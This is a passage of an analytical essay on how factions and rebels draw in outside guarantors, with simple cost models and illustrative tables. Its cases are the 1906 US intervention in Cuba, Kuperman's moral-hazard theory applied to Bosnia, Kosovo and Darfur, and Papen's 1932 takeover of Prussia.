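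Roosevelt also could not credibly promise to stay away if the government disappeared. Taft thought that American property worth $200 million might burn within ten days without a peace agreement. On 27 September Senator Joseph Foraker objected that the president could not intervene under the treaty without Congress. Roosevelt answered that he did not intend to act against the established government, and was preparing to act only because it had abdicated. According to the historian David Lockmiller's *La base legal de la intervención de los Estados Unidos en Cuba*, Roosevelt added that he would be neglecting his duty if chaos came and he hesitated to land troops. His answer was meant to reassure Foraker, but it also shows that an abdication would be enough to bring the Americans in.

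### The failed compromise

Taft and Bacon concluded that the government had flagrantly abused its power in the election and had little support outside one province. Taft told Roosevelt that defending the government would mean fighting "the whole Cuban people".

Taft and Bacon instead proposed a compromise, which Magoon sets out. The vice-president and all members of Congress, governors and provincial councillors elected in December 1905 would resign, and the rebels would give up their arms. A commission of three lawyers chosen by each party and one by Roosevelt would draft new laws, including an electoral law. Cuba would then hold elections on 1 January 1907. They wanted Palma to remain president because property owners trusted him and an abrupt change might damage the island's credit.

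The Liberals accepted the plan without changes. It gave them much of what the rebels had reportedly asked for two weeks earlier. Palma and the Moderates refused it. Palma told Taft that his honour was at stake, and the Cuban secretary of state demanded to know why the Americans had come to Cuba to deal with men in arms against its government.

On 25 September, in *Telegram from William H. Taft to Theodore Roosevelt* (1906), Taft reported that the whole government planned to resign and advised Roosevelt to take control of the island. In a message quoted in *This Day in Cuban History* (2018), Roosevelt begged Palma to stay until a temporary Cuban government could take over. Palma refused. Taft reported that by the 27th Palma had sent Congress his resignation and asked the United States to govern.

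### The missing quorum

Congress could still have chosen another president. In *La sesión que provocó la caída de la República en 1906*, Carlos Márquez Sterling describes the attempts to find one. Taft was willing to accept a Moderate or a neutral candidate. The Liberals proposed two names at a meeting in the house of Ricardo Dolz, the Moderate president of the Senate, but the Moderates rejected both as too close to the Liberals. When one of the visitors warned that Cubans must settle the matter themselves or see the Americans intervene, Dolz said he preferred intervention, which he considered at least a lawful condition.

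On the morning of 28 September the Liberals debated whether to boycott Congress themselves. Their leader, Alfredo Zayas, wanted to, until Manuel Sanguily, one of the two proposed presidents, persuaded the meeting that a boycott would disgrace them. Congress met and voted 47 to 13 to ask Palma to withdraw his resignation. He refused again. The Moderates then argued in private for three hours about whether to return to the chamber, while Dolz and the vice-president, Domingo Méndez Capote, called the waverers traitors. Márquez Sterling lists 20 who voted to stay away and 15 who voted to go back.

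The session failed for lack of a quorum. Palma had joined the Moderates partly to overcome the two-thirds rule, and they had now used that rule to leave Cuba without a government. Taft had told Roosevelt that day to expect this, followed by an American landing. Marines came ashore that night to guard the treasury. On 29 September Taft proclaimed a provisional government, on the grounds that Congress had neither acted on Palma's resignation nor elected a successor. Lockmiller doubts that the United States would have formally intervened if Palma had stayed or Congress had promptly replaced him.

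### When sabotage pays

A faction in the Moderates' position can accept rule by its rivals, which is worth r to it, or sabotage the government at a cost of k. If it chooses sabotage, the guarantor comes with probability g, and the faction gets the guarantor's rule, worth v. Otherwise it gets disorder, worth d. Sabotage pays when

gv + (1 − g)d − k > r.

Suppose that v is 30, d is −20, k is 5 and r is 0. Sabotage is then worth 25 to the faction if the guarantor intervenes and −25 if it stays away, so the faction should go ahead if it thinks the chance of intervention is more than one half. The table changes one value at a time.

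| Change | Chance of intervention above which sabotage pays |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rivals would rule more harshly (r = −10) | 30% |
| Rivals offer a share of power (r = 10) | 70% |
| Sabotage costs nothing (k = 0) | 40% |
| The guarantor's rule is less attractive (v = 10) | 83% |

By 28 September the Moderates had good reason to think that intervention was nearly certain if Congress failed to act. The risk of disorder then hardly affected their calculation, and they only had to prefer American rule to Liberal rule by enough to make sabotage worthwhile. Sabotage took little effort, since they only had to stay away from Congress. Roosevelt's reluctance made so little difference for the same reason, because lowering g, the probability of intervention, from 95 to 80 per cent would not deter a faction whose threshold was 50.

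The condition fits the Liberals less well, because they were winning the war and might have taken Havana if the Americans had not intervened. If a faction values "disorder" at 10 because it expects to win, and the other values are unchanged, sabotage is its better option at any value of g. The revolt therefore does not prove that its leaders were counting on intervention, although their threats against American property suggest that they wanted to influence Washington. Walking out, by contrast, would have ruined the Moderates unless somebody kept the rebels out of Havana.

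The Liberals' success also made sabotage more attractive to the Moderates. With 10,000 rebels around Havana, the Moderates had little hope of keeping power without outside help, and the danger to foreign property made it harder for Roosevelt to avoid intervening.

### Calculation, exhaustion or principle

Pérez argues that both parties deliberately created conditions that would require intervention. The Liberals created military ones because they could not win a rigged election, and the Moderates created political ones because they could not win the war. The New Zealand Herald's *The Cuban Rebellion* (1906) similarly reported that both sides wanted the United States to intervene and have some control over the island.

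But the Liberals could want American help without wanting an American governor. They accepted the compromise and, after some hesitation, attended Congress. On the final day they were trying to keep a Cuban government in place, which Pérez's account of matching strategies tends to obscure.

Palma may simply have had enough. He was in his seventies, and Sleeper found him "exceedingly nervous" and reluctant to talk. His decision to leave even if the fighting stopped would have been an odd threat, because Roosevelt could not have kept him in office by sending troops. He had seemed more flexible on 1 September, when Sleeper passed on word in *Letter from Jacob Sleeper to Elihu Root* (1906) that Palma was more open to a settlement than he admitted in public. A committee of Cuban veterans was trying to mediate at the time.

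The Moderates also had a serious objection to the compromise. Márquez Sterling attributes a moral philosophy to Palma and a political doctrine to Méndez Capote, who insisted that the rebels disarm before any arbitration. Méndez Capote thought the deal would bring a couple of months of uneasy peace before the next revolt. A government that gives up seats to armed men encourages others to take up arms, and Taft privately admitted that concessions to the rebels set a bad precedent. Lockmiller, whose main concern is the intervention's legality, likewise describes a government that could not restore order and would not bargain with armed rebels.

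Principle is a better explanation for the Moderates' refusal of Taft's plan than for their absence from Congress. They could have rejected the plan and still attended to propose their own president, whom Taft might have accepted. That president would have needed American protection from the rebels and might not have got it. But 15 of the 35 members at the private meeting were ready to return, so at least some Moderates saw an alternative to leaving the country without a government. Dolz's stated preference for intervention is the clearest sign of calculation among the leaders, but it does not show what the other 19 members who were not ready to return were thinking after three hours of accusations of treason.

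### Who gained from the occupation

The United States governed Cuba until 28 January 1909. The Moderates avoided an immediate Liberal takeover, and many of their supporters kept their government jobs for a while. Magoon reports that the Liberals asked the Americans to immediately dismiss enough Moderates to give Liberals a fair share of posts. Taft and Bacon refused and decided to appoint Liberals only as positions became vacant.

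The delay did not help the Moderates. The Liberals won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1908, and José Miguel Gómez became president with Zayas as vice president. Michael Zeuske argues in *Clientelas regionales, alianzas interraciales y poder nacional* that the Liberals had used the American treaty to reach power with hardly any fighting. An American intelligence report that he cites described the rebel campaign in Gómez's home province as "a sort of political picnic", because most of the men there never heard a shot.

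Others who had joined the revolt gained less. Black officers who had supported the Liberals became disillusioned with their leaders, and Zeuske dates the beginnings of a separate party, the Partido Independiente de Color, to the end of 1906. Ordinary Cubans avoided a longer civil war but spent more than two years under a governor they had not elected.

Roosevelt had tried to avoid the occupation, and he did not prolong it. In January 1908 Taft warned him of "important interests" that wanted the Americans to stay for years, and Roosevelt ordered them out by 1 February 1909. Vitor considers the occupation a success because it pacified the island and met Washington's limited aims. But it left the causes of the revolt largely in place. Whichever party controlled the government still controlled thousands of jobs, and the losing party could still appeal to the United States under the treaty.

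### The revolts of 1912 and 1917

The revolt of 1912 only weakly resembles the events of 1906. The Partido Independiente de Color rose against Gómez's government after Congress had banned parties organised by race. Threats to foreign property could put pressure on Havana, as they had in 1906, but the party's members had less reason to expect favourable treatment from an American governor. Zeuske finds that in American intelligence files on the 1906 revolt, a Black general already represented what white readers feared. In the faction's condition, v was therefore probably low. American marines landed in 1912, but only to guard property, and Gómez stayed in office.

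In 1917 the Liberals came closer to repeating what they had done in 1906. President Mario García Menocal, a Conservative, had won re-election in a vote where the ballots outnumbered the qualified voters. *Liberal Revolt in Cuba 1917* recounts that the Supreme Court upheld the Liberals' protest and that several provinces were due to vote again in February. Before the new voting was finished, the Liberals rebelled, and Gómez prepared to march on Havana. This time Washington warned the rebels that it did not support revolutions, and Menocal remained president. The rebels still had a grievance about fraud, but intervention was now likely to help the government they wanted to remove.

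By 1920 the Liberals could draw the United States in without a revolt. In August they announced a boycott of the coming election, and one of them warned Washington that revolution would follow. According to Pérez, the State Department promised to send observers, and the Liberals rejoined the campaign. When both sides claimed victory in November, the Liberals asked Washington to mediate, and President Woodrow Wilson sent General Enoch Crowder to take charge of the dispute. The Liberals had given up very little by making the threat, but their complaints were real. Menocal's government had removed Liberal judges, mayors and governors from office, and killings of Liberals had increased during the campaign.

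## Provoking atrocities to bring in outside forces

Cuba's Moderates brought in the Americans by staying away from Congress. Rebels who want help under the 2005 World Summit doctrine have a harder task, because it allows outside powers to act only when a government is "manifestly failing" to protect people from atrocities. But rebels can try to provoke that failure by attacking a government that is likely to respond by massacring civilians.

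The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) that the prospect of foreign protection has caused some of the killing it was meant to prevent. He claims that a state that commits mass killing is usually retaliating against a group whose members have taken up arms. If people in a vulnerable group expect foreigners to protect them, rebellion looks less dangerous and more likely to succeed, so they are more likely to rebel. But the foreigners usually come too late, or with too little force, to stop the retaliation.

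The guarantee can be uncertain and unwritten. Bosnia and Kosovo, Kuperman's two main cases, came before the 2005 doctrine, and their leaders based their hopes on threats from Western governments and on what outside powers had recently done for others. Kuperman also defines humanitarian intervention broadly, as any foreign action, from public condemnation to air strikes, meant mainly to protect civilians from their own state. The definition includes condemnation because even that can raise hopes of stronger action. This breadth makes the theory easier to confirm, since many rebel groups can expect somebody abroad to condemn their government.

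### Reckless rebellion and deliberate provocation

Some rebel leaders recklessly rebel even though they know that the state may massacre their people and that they could not prevent it, because they expect foreigners to deter or stop the massacre. Other leaders want the massacre. They attack police or officials to provoke the state into killing civilians from the rebels' own group, because they think the deaths will bring in foreign forces. Kuperman compares the first kind of leader to a car owner who parks on an unsafe street because the car is insured, and the second to one who arranges for the car to be stolen.

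If the government does not retaliate, rebels who wanted a massacre have failed and may attack again, whereas rebels who were only reckless have been lucky. Kuperman's *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) still counts both as moral hazard if the rebels expected retaliation to bring outside help that would let them win, and accepted the civilian deaths in advance. In terms of the condition for sabotage in the Cuban case, much of the harm falls on villagers whom the leaders never consulted.

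A state that rebels have provoked remains responsible for the people it kills. Kuperman says so explicitly, and the theory does not imply otherwise, because it is about why rebels took the risk. Provocation does not force a government to respond with mass killing, and some governments facing popular guerrillas have made concessions instead, as the Netherlands did in Indonesia in the 1940s and the Philippines did in its war with Moro rebels.

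### How often mass killing is retaliation

Kuperman supports the claim about retaliation with three sets of figures. Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr listed 44 episodes of genocide and political mass murder between 1943 and 1988, and in at least 30 of them the victims' group had challenged the state's authority. Helen Fein identified 19 genocides between 1945 and 1988 and classified at least 11 as retribution for a threat. Benjamin Valentino and two co-authors studied mass killing since 1945 and found that it became 18 times as likely when both the threat from guerrillas and civilian support for the guerrillas rose from moderate to high.

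The eighteenfold increase is a correlation, and Kuperman acknowledges that atrocities may cause support for the guerrillas rather than result from it. Fein's count includes retaliation for threats that the killers only perceived, so some of the victims may have threatened nobody.

The political scientist Jon Western disputes Kuperman's interpretation and complains that writers on moral hazard use "provocation" in conflicting ways. His objection matters for the count of 30 in 44 because a declaration of independence and an ambush on a police patrol both challenge the state's authority, but people who vote for independence have not attacked anyone.

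The figures from Harff, Gurr and Fein also end in 1988, before humanitarian intervention became common. They suggest that armed challenges often precede mass killing, but they cannot show that the prospect of foreign help causes them. If anything, they show that many groups took up arms when they had little reason to expect humanitarian intervention.

In data for 1995 that Kuperman cites, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups, about 8 per cent, were fighting at or above the level of a medium-sized guerrilla campaign. Kuperman takes this as a reason to look for a special explanation when a weak group does provoke a state that could destroy it. But the low figure also limits how much the expectation of rescue can explain. Foreign forces had already gone into Iraq, Somalia, Croatia and Bosnia to protect civilians by then, yet few groups were fighting on that scale.

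### Five explanations for a rebellion that looks suicidal

To test the theory, Kuperman interviewed at least a dozen Bosnian Muslim leaders and at least a dozen Kosovo Albanian leaders. He compared their accounts with press reports from the time and with interviews of their political opponents. Evidence for any of the other four explanations in the table would have counted against moral hazard.

| Why a weak group might rebel | What Kuperman found in Bosnia | What Kuperman found in Kosovo |
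|---|---|---|
| Its leaders did not expect retaliation | Most believed the Serbs' repeated threats | Pacifists and militants both expected it |
| They expected a massacre whatever they did | Most felt safe as long as Bosnia stayed in Yugoslavia | Leaders thought Serbia would hold back if they did |
| They expected to win alone | They knew they were too weak | Militants had at most a few hundred weapons until 1997 |
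| They expected intervention to let them win | Nearly all thought recognition would bring protection | Rebel leaders said they had planned on it |
| They were not calculating as a group | Not tested directly | Not tested directly |

Kuperman thought the evidence for the fourth explanation was so strong that he did not need to test the last one. He should still have tested it, because the leaders were divided in both places, and a faction can calculate carefully and still lead its group into a war that most of the group's leaders would have avoided.

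### Bosnia

Muslims made up 44 per cent of the population of Bosnia, a republic of Yugoslavia, and Serbs at least 31 per cent. After Slovenia and Croatia seceded in June 1991, Serb and Yugoslav forces took about a third of Croatia. Bosnia's Muslim leaders then considered two ways to avoid the same fate. In July their president, Alija Izetbegović, agreed to keep Bosnia in what remained of Yugoslavia, but the Muslim side withdrew within days and began buying arms secretly. In February and March 1992 they at least twice accepted a European plan to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons before it became independent, but backed out each time.

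The United States and the European Community promised in March to recognise Bosnia the following month even without cantons, and the Muslims declared independence. Serb forces responded by taking about 70 per cent of the republic, killing thousands of people and driving out hundreds of thousands within weeks. The war lasted three and a half years and killed about 100,000 people, most of them Muslims. It ended with an ethnic division similar to the one the Muslim leaders had rejected.

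The timing of the secession is some of Kuperman's best evidence. The Muslims did not secede in the summer of 1991, when the Serbs were busy in Croatia, but did so in March 1992, before their own forces were ready. Both decisions look foolish if they hoped to win alone, but make sense if the leaders wanted foreign recognition first because they expected foreign protection to follow, and feared that the offer might lapse.

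The leaders' own accounts are consistent with this. Izetbegović said he had expected other countries to recognise Bosnia and then defend it. Haris Silajdžić, who became foreign minister, called the negotiations "just a farce to buy legitimacy". Omer Behmen, an influential official in the ruling party, said the Muslims had to keep fighting until other countries intervened. The leaders had expected secession to lead to at least several thousand deaths.

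However, these interviews took place in 1999 and 2000, when leaders who had won much less than they wanted had reason to say that foreigners had let them down. Silajdžić and Behmen were also the only interviewees who claimed that the Muslims would have suffered violence even if Bosnia had stayed in Yugoslavia. Kuperman discounts Silajdžić's claim because it conflicts with something else he said. But if the two men believed it, they had less to lose by seceding than the theory assumes. One faction of the leadership also rejected the cantons because it feared they would be the first step towards ethnic cleansing.

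Most of the leaders told Kuperman that if they had known what would happen, they would still have seceded, but only after collecting more arms and foreign support. This is good evidence that the hope of rescue made them act too early, but weaker evidence that it caused the war, which might have come later with a better-armed Muslim side. Before the war, the Muslims were more reckless than deliberately provocative, since they avoided clashes with the Yugoslav army that might have cost them recognition.

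### Kosovo

The evidence of deliberate provocation is clearer in Kosovo. Serbia revoked the province's autonomy in 1989, and Albanians, who made up 80 to 90 per cent of its people, lost most of their government jobs. For eight years they mostly followed Ibrahim Rugova, who told them to boycott Serbian institutions and build their own schools and clinics without taking up arms. Then, in late 1997, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a small militant group, began repeated shootings of Serbian police.

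In February 1998 Serbia responded with a campaign that killed several hundred civilians by the end of the year. The American envoy Richard Holbrooke threatened air strikes in the autumn, and the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, agreed to a ceasefire and withdrew troops. The KLA used the pause to reoccupy territory and attack again. Milošević later rejected an American peace plan, and NATO began bombing in March 1999. Serb forces then expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed about 10,000. Milošević gave in after 11 weeks of bombing.

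Several people on the Albanian side described the strategy openly. Hashim Thaçi, a founder of the KLA, said the group knew that any armed action would bring ruthless retaliation and endanger a great many civilians. Emrush Xhemajli, a KLA commander, said the attacks had no military value and were meant to make the enemy "become more vicious". Dugi Gorani, who negotiated for the Albanians, said every Albanian realised that intervention came nearer as more civilians died. These accounts are also retrospective, but Kuperman found a 1993 press report of a plan to start a guerrilla war and hold out until Western allies attacked.

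The theory explains the KLA's tactics better than it explains when the group decided to fight. Xhemajli dated that decision to 1993 and said that without foreign support the KLA would have planned for a war of 10 to 15 years while it tried to win that support. The KLA therefore seems to have been willing to fight for a long time before any outside intervention. In 1997 it obtained weapons that people had looted in neighbouring Albania, which Kuperman interprets as the means to carry out an existing plan. But a rebel group that badly wanted independence might have used the guns whether or not it expected NATO to intervene.

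Rugova also hoped for foreign support, and he believed that avoiding violence would win it. Western governments gave Kosovo little attention while he was in charge and much more once the shooting started. The Albanian journalist Veton Surroi had warned them in 1996 that they were teaching people to distrust peaceful methods. Earlier foreign help for the pacifists might have discouraged rebellion.

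Most of the deaths and expulsions came after the bombing began, so Serbia was responding to NATO as well as to the KLA. Kuperman thinks that without Western threats Serbia might have put down the rebellion with a few hundred deaths. That is plausible, because the KLA was close to defeat in the autumn of 1998, but nobody can know what Milošević would have done with the province after winning.

### Darfur and how much help rebels can expect

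In February 2003 rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, attacked a much stronger government. Whitty, in *Darfurian Rebel Leaders and the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, puts the number of people killed over the next five years at 200,000 to 400,000. About two million fled their homes. Like Kuperman, Whitty asks why the rebels fought when they had so little chance of success and should have expected retaliation.

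Kuperman (2009), in *Darfur*, compared moral hazard with four other explanations and concluded that the hope of intervention had made the rebellion larger and longer. He found the other explanations less plausible but could not completely rule them out. This claim is more cautious than the one about Bosnia and Kosovo, because the hope of intervention could have prolonged the war without starting it.

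There is more evidence for the effect on the length of the war. The rebels had seen an earlier rebellion in southern Sudan win major concessions after foreign sanctions and aid. In 2006, when troops from other African countries were already in Darfur and foreign pressure on Sudan was rising, most rebel factions rejected a peace agreement. However, the agreement offered only marginal concessions, so they may have rejected it because it was a bad deal. Whatever the rebels hoped for, international inquiries and the International Criminal Court found the Sudanese government responsible for the worst atrocities, as an article from the Carnegie Council notes.

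Kuperman reports that some sceptics think any moral hazard is confined to the Balkans, because NATO has not carried out comparable humanitarian operations elsewhere. But he counts 20 states to which outside powers had sent troops to protect civilians since 1990, though some of these missions were small or late. He also says that responding to every major outbreak of violence in the 1990s would have taken hundreds of thousands of soldiers, far more than the world could deploy. A rebel who looked at the whole record would probably expect little outside help.

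But rebels may not judge their chances by the whole record of interventions. In 1998 a KLA commander could recall that NATO had bombed the same enemy in Bosnia three years earlier, and could hear American officials threatening to do it again. Darfur's rebels had no comparable threat to rely on when they began. The rarity of intervention is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that the 2005 doctrine encourages rebellion everywhere than to Kuperman's account of Kosovo. Even a small chance of rescue might also persuade leaders to rebel if they care little about the civilians they endanger or see no peaceful way to get what they want.

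### Is it really moral hazard?

Robert Rauchhaus argues that moral hazard requires hidden action, and rebellions are usually easy to see. Western governments knew that the KLA was attacking police, and in its confidential minutes NATO called the KLA the main initiator of the violence. If the guarantor can see who is provoking whom, it could in principle refuse to help the provoker.

In 1998 NATO officials repeatedly said that NATO would not become the KLA's air force, but the following year it bombed Serbia. Kuperman explains that the rebels did not believe the warning because they expected pictures of dead civilians to force the West to act. As in the Samaritan's dilemma, NATO could not credibly threaten to stay away. Kuperman proposes withholding intervention from rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate, but this policy would have to overcome the same disbelief.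 Rauchhaus may therefore be right that the standard model of moral hazard does not fit, but rebels can still take more risks because they expect rescue.

Arman Grigorian accepts that the threat of intervention can make a minority more radical, but argues that this does not explain a war. If both sides think there is a 60 per cent chance that NATO will intervene, the rebels will demand more, but the government also has more to lose by fighting and should offer more. The threat should therefore change the terms of the settlement, not the chance of violence. Grigorian instead explains the fighting by each side's uncertainty about the others' intentions.

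R. Harrison Wagner argues that the prospect of intervention may make violence more likely for reasons that have little to do with moral hazard. If two sides disagree about whether help will come, or how much it will achieve, each may expect to gain more by fighting than the other is willing to concede. Kosovo offers some support for this. In March 1999 the US House of Representatives approved sending peacekeepers by only 219 votes to 191, and President Bill Clinton publicly ruled out a ground war. Milošević had reason to doubt that NATO would persist, though the Kosovo Liberation Army had reason to hope it would.

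Kuperman recognises the puzzle and suggests at least six reasons why the same threat might encourage rebels without restraining the state. They include wishful thinking on both sides, uncertainty about the intervention, and a government's wish to frighten other groups that might rebel. These reasons are reasonable, but they mean that the expectation of rescue is only part of the cause. Even a generous guarantor might cause much less fighting if its intentions were perfectly clear to everyone.

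Grigorian also objects to counting cases in which foreigners encouraged the rebels. American officials urged Izetbegović to abandon the cantons, and Gorani recalled a foreign diplomat saying that nobody would pay lasting attention to Kosovo until 5,000 people had died there. If an outside power wants a rebellion and gets one, the rebels are not exploiting its protection. In Bosnia, though, the Americans seem to have hoped that recognition would deter the Serbs. The Muslims took a risk because they expected protection that the United States had never intended to provide, so the case still fits Kuperman's theory reasonably well.

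### When protection lowers the death toll

A guarantee can make war more likely and still save lives if it makes wars much less deadly. Kydd and Straus (2013) modeled this tradeoff formally in *The Road to Hell?*. A credible threat of intervention discourages a government from committing atrocities, but it also encourages rebellion by strengthening a weak minority and making war less damaging for it. They found that this encouragement does less harm if the outside power is relatively neutral and the people who decide on atrocities would face other consequences. They concluded that, with suitable institutions, a stronger commitment to stop atrocities should reduce the expected number of atrocities.

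The following invented figures show why neutrality and speed both matter. The expected death toll is the chance of war multiplied by the number of civilians who would die if it happened.

| What outsiders do | Chance of war | Civilian deaths if war comes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Raise hopes but arrive too late | 20% | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Arrive in time and help the rebels win | 20% | 30,000 | 6,000 |
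| Arrive in time and protect civilians without taking sides | 12% | 30,000 | 3,600 |

Rebels have more to gain from starting a war if outside help favours them, so fewer should take the risk if the intervening force is neutral. Penalties for individual leaders, such as prosecution after the war, could also discourage atrocities without giving the rebels military help. But in practice, a force that stops a government from attacking a rebel region will usually help the rebels, whether or not that is intended, as Holbrooke's ceasefire helped the KLA.

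*Do Humanitarian Interventions Help Humanity?* (Auger, Chang and Sanders, 2017) is more favourable to biased intervention. In the model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, and casualties on both sides rise with the total amount of arms. An outside power protects one side by reducing the casualties each weapon causes on that side. This protection increases the two sides' combined arms, which is the moral hazard, but total casualties still fall.

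Suppose that victory is worth 100 to each side, and that each unit of arms costs its owner 1 and causes casualties worth 1 on each side. Without intervention, the two sides buy 25 units in total, and casualties come to 50. If the outside power halves the casualties each unit of arms causes among the rebels, total arms rise to 28.6, but total casualties fall to 42.9. The rebels' casualties fall from 25 to 14.3, while the government's rise from 25 to 28.6. The rebels' chance of victory rises from 50 to 57 per cent.

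The model assumes that the protection works. If both sides buy arms expecting the rebels to be protected, and the protection fails to arrive, the same formula gives casualties of 57.1, more than if nobody had promised protection. The model also assumes that both sides will arm, so it can't show whether protection starts rebellions that would not otherwise happen. Auger and colleagues therefore answer the claim that intervention makes an existing war bloodier, but do not address much of Kuperman's argument.

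The effect of intervention also depends on the kind of help. In *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues find that making war less destructive for everyone can make conflict more likely, because it removes a reason to avoid fighting. Kydd applied a related model to Syria in *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* (2017) and *Penalizing Atrocities* (2022). In the later paper, strengthening rebels until neither side can win leads the government to commit more atrocities and prolongs the war. Penalizing the killing of civilians makes war more likely but can still reduce the expected number of atrocities. Kydd argues that this fits Syria, where American aid to the rebels did not produce a settlement, while threats and limited strikes had some success in deterring chemical attacks.

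### Statistical tests

Case studies of places where war broke out cannot show how often the hope of rescue leads to war, because they omit groups that had similar hopes and stayed peaceful. Western makes this objection to Kuperman's choice of cases. He also points out that ethnic conflict declined after 1993, as humanitarian intervention was becoming more accepted. This suggests that the new norm did not have a large effect on rebellion, but other changes could explain the decline, such as the end of the wars that followed the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

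Cunningham (2016), in *Preventing Civil War*, argues that the possibility of large-scale outside intervention can deter civil wars. This need not contradict Kuperman, because the effect depends on which side the outsiders would help. Potential rebels who expect foreign troops to defend the government have a reason not to rebel. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union claimed a right to intervene against counter-revolution in other communist states, and no member of its alliance, the Warsaw Pact, had a civil war.

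Statistical tests are difficult mainly because nobody can directly observe what potential rebels expect. *Do Major-Power Interventions Encourage the Onset of Civil Conflict?* (Gibilisco and Montero, 2022) estimates those expectations from how rebels and major powers behaved in the second half of the twentieth century. It includes countries that never had a civil war, which avoids the problem with Kuperman's cases. According to its model, the risk of civil war worldwide would have risen substantially if the major powers had committed themselves to intervening less, and would have changed little if they had committed themselves to intervening more.

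The United States was an exception. If it alone had committed to intervening more, the risk would have increased, as Kuperman's theory would predict if rebels expected American help. However, the study covers intervention for any motive, mostly during the Cold War and often in support of governments. It is good evidence against the view that outside intervention generally encourages civil war, but only indirect evidence about promises to protect civilians.

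Intervention might also prolong wars. Fukutomi (2025), in *Could humanitarian intervention fuel the conflict instead of ending it?*, starts from the idea that wars end when every side is exhausted or one side wins decisively, and that an outside force can delay both. Watanabe, in *Do International Interventions Prolong Civil Conflicts?*, tried to separate the effect of an intervention from the effect of expecting one, and found that intervention did not make conflicts longer after allowing for expectations. If that is right, the expectation of intervention may prolong wars more than intervention does.

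## Guarantors that cause or declare the failure themselves

Kosovo's rebels and Cuba's Moderates had to draw in an outside power. A guarantor that wants control of a territory doesn't need local actors to draw it in, because it can cause the failure, let it happen or declare that it has happened.

### When producing a failure pays

Suppose that governing a region would be worth G to the guarantor, compared with leaving the local government in place. Producing the failure costs it k, including any harm that the disorder does to the guarantor itself. Others expose what it did with probability p, and exposure costs it a penalty F. Producing the failure pays when

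G > k + pF.

A guarantor can cause disorder, for instance by lifting a restriction that kept two armed groups apart. It can withhold help until the disorder is bad enough to trigger intervention. Or it can declare a failure where there is little sign of one. In the invented figures below, control is worth 50.

| Method | Cost of producing the failure | Chance of exposure | Total expected cost if the penalty is 100 | Total expected cost if the penalty is 10 |
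|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause disorder | 20 | 40% | 60 | 24 |
| Withhold help until disorder comes | 5 | 10% | 15 | 6 |
| Declare a failure where there is little | 1 | 90% | 91 | 10 |

Under the heavy penalty, only withholding help is worthwhile, because few people can prove that a guarantor that sent police late could have sent them sooner. A false claim of failure is easier to expose, since anyone can see that a region is peaceful. Under the light penalty, all three methods are worthwhile.

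Courts often only reinstate the ousted government. The guarantor then loses the 50 it had gained but faces no further penalty. If the court reverses nine out of ten false declarations, the guarantor's average loss from making one is 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, which is still less than the 50 it gains. The guarantor also governs the region while the case is pending.

### Prussia in the summer of 1932

Prussia had about two-thirds of Germany's land and people. Its government sat in Berlin alongside the national government (the Reich), which relied on Prussian officials to carry out much of its policy. In the state election of 24 April 1932, the Nazis won 162 of the 423 seats and the Communists 57, so no majority was possible without one of them. The coalition under the Social Democrat Otto Braun stayed on as a caretaker government.

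The governing parties had prepared for this less than two weeks before the election by changing the rules so that a new premier would need an absolute majority even in a second ballot. Messer (1988), in *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten betreffend die Wiederherstellung der öffentlichen Sicherheit und Ordnung*, a German legal thesis, attributes the cabinet's survival entirely to this change. Braun also needed the Reich's emergency powers to pass a budget. Prussia therefore had a real constitutional problem, but so did Bavaria, Saxony and several other states with caretaker governments, and the Reich left those governments in office.

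Franz von Papen became chancellor at the beginning of June, without a majority in the Reichstag, the national parliament. On 14 June his government lifted the ban that President Paul von Hindenburg had imposed two months earlier on the SA, the Nazi storm troopers. Papen hoped that the Nazis would tolerate his government in return. He also pressed for a coalition of Nazis, conservatives and the Catholic Centre Party in Prussia, but the talks failed by the end of the month because the Nazis demanded too much power.

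Meanwhile Nazis and Communists fought in the streets. The Reich later gave the courts a list of 461 bloody clashes between 1 June and 20 July that left 82 people dead and 400 seriously injured. The editors' introduction to Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung's *A Bloody Conclusion to the Election Campaign* (1932) links the violence to the end of the SA ban and calls the campaign the republic's bloodiest yet. The link is plausible, though the national election due on 31 July would have brought rival groups into the streets anyway.

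### A decree signed before the riot that justified it

On 17 July the SA marched through a Communist district of Altona, a Prussian city next to Hamburg. Gunfire broke out, and the usual count is 18 dead, although Messer cites counts of 14 and 15. Three days later the Reich removed the Prussian government for failing to keep order. The riot had given Papen "some semblance of excuse", according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1932).

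Papen had made the decision before the riot. By Messer's account, his government decided on 11 July to take over Prussia, and the next day it set the takeover for ten in the morning on 20 July. On 14 July Papen took the drafts to Hindenburg's estate at Neudeck. Hindenburg signed them undated and let Papen choose when to use them. The official text, translated by Tschentscher in *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order*, is dated 20 July, so readers of the gazette could not have known that Hindenburg had signed it before the riot.

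Altona therefore can't have been the reason for the decision, but Messer thinks news of earlier violence may have helped to persuade Hindenburg, who had been reluctant to keep governing by emergency decree. Nazis and members of a republican militia had fought at Ohlau, in Silesia, the Sunday before.

On 20 July Papen summoned Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, and Braun's deputy to the chancellery at the planned hour. He dismissed Braun and Severing and made himself head of the Prussian government. The other ministers refused to attend a cabinet meeting under him that afternoon, so he dismissed them too. Severing said he would yield only to force, but a few officers were enough to remove him. Soldiers arrested the Berlin police chief and held him until he gave up his post in writing. In the following days the Reich removed about 105 senior Prussian officials.

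### The State Court's split ruling

Prussia's ministers appealed that same evening to the State Court, which decided disputes between the Reich and the states. The Reichstag could in principle have forced Hindenburg to withdraw the decree, but it had not sat since Papen's government had it dissolved in early June. On 25 July the court declined to suspend any part of the takeover, reasoning that splitting authority in Prussia would cause confusion. It gave its final judgment on 25 October.

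In the October hearings, Arnold Brecht argued for Prussia that the Reich itself had set off the violence by lifting the SA ban. The Reich's representative denied any collusion with the Nazis and said that lifting the ban gave them an outlet for their anger.

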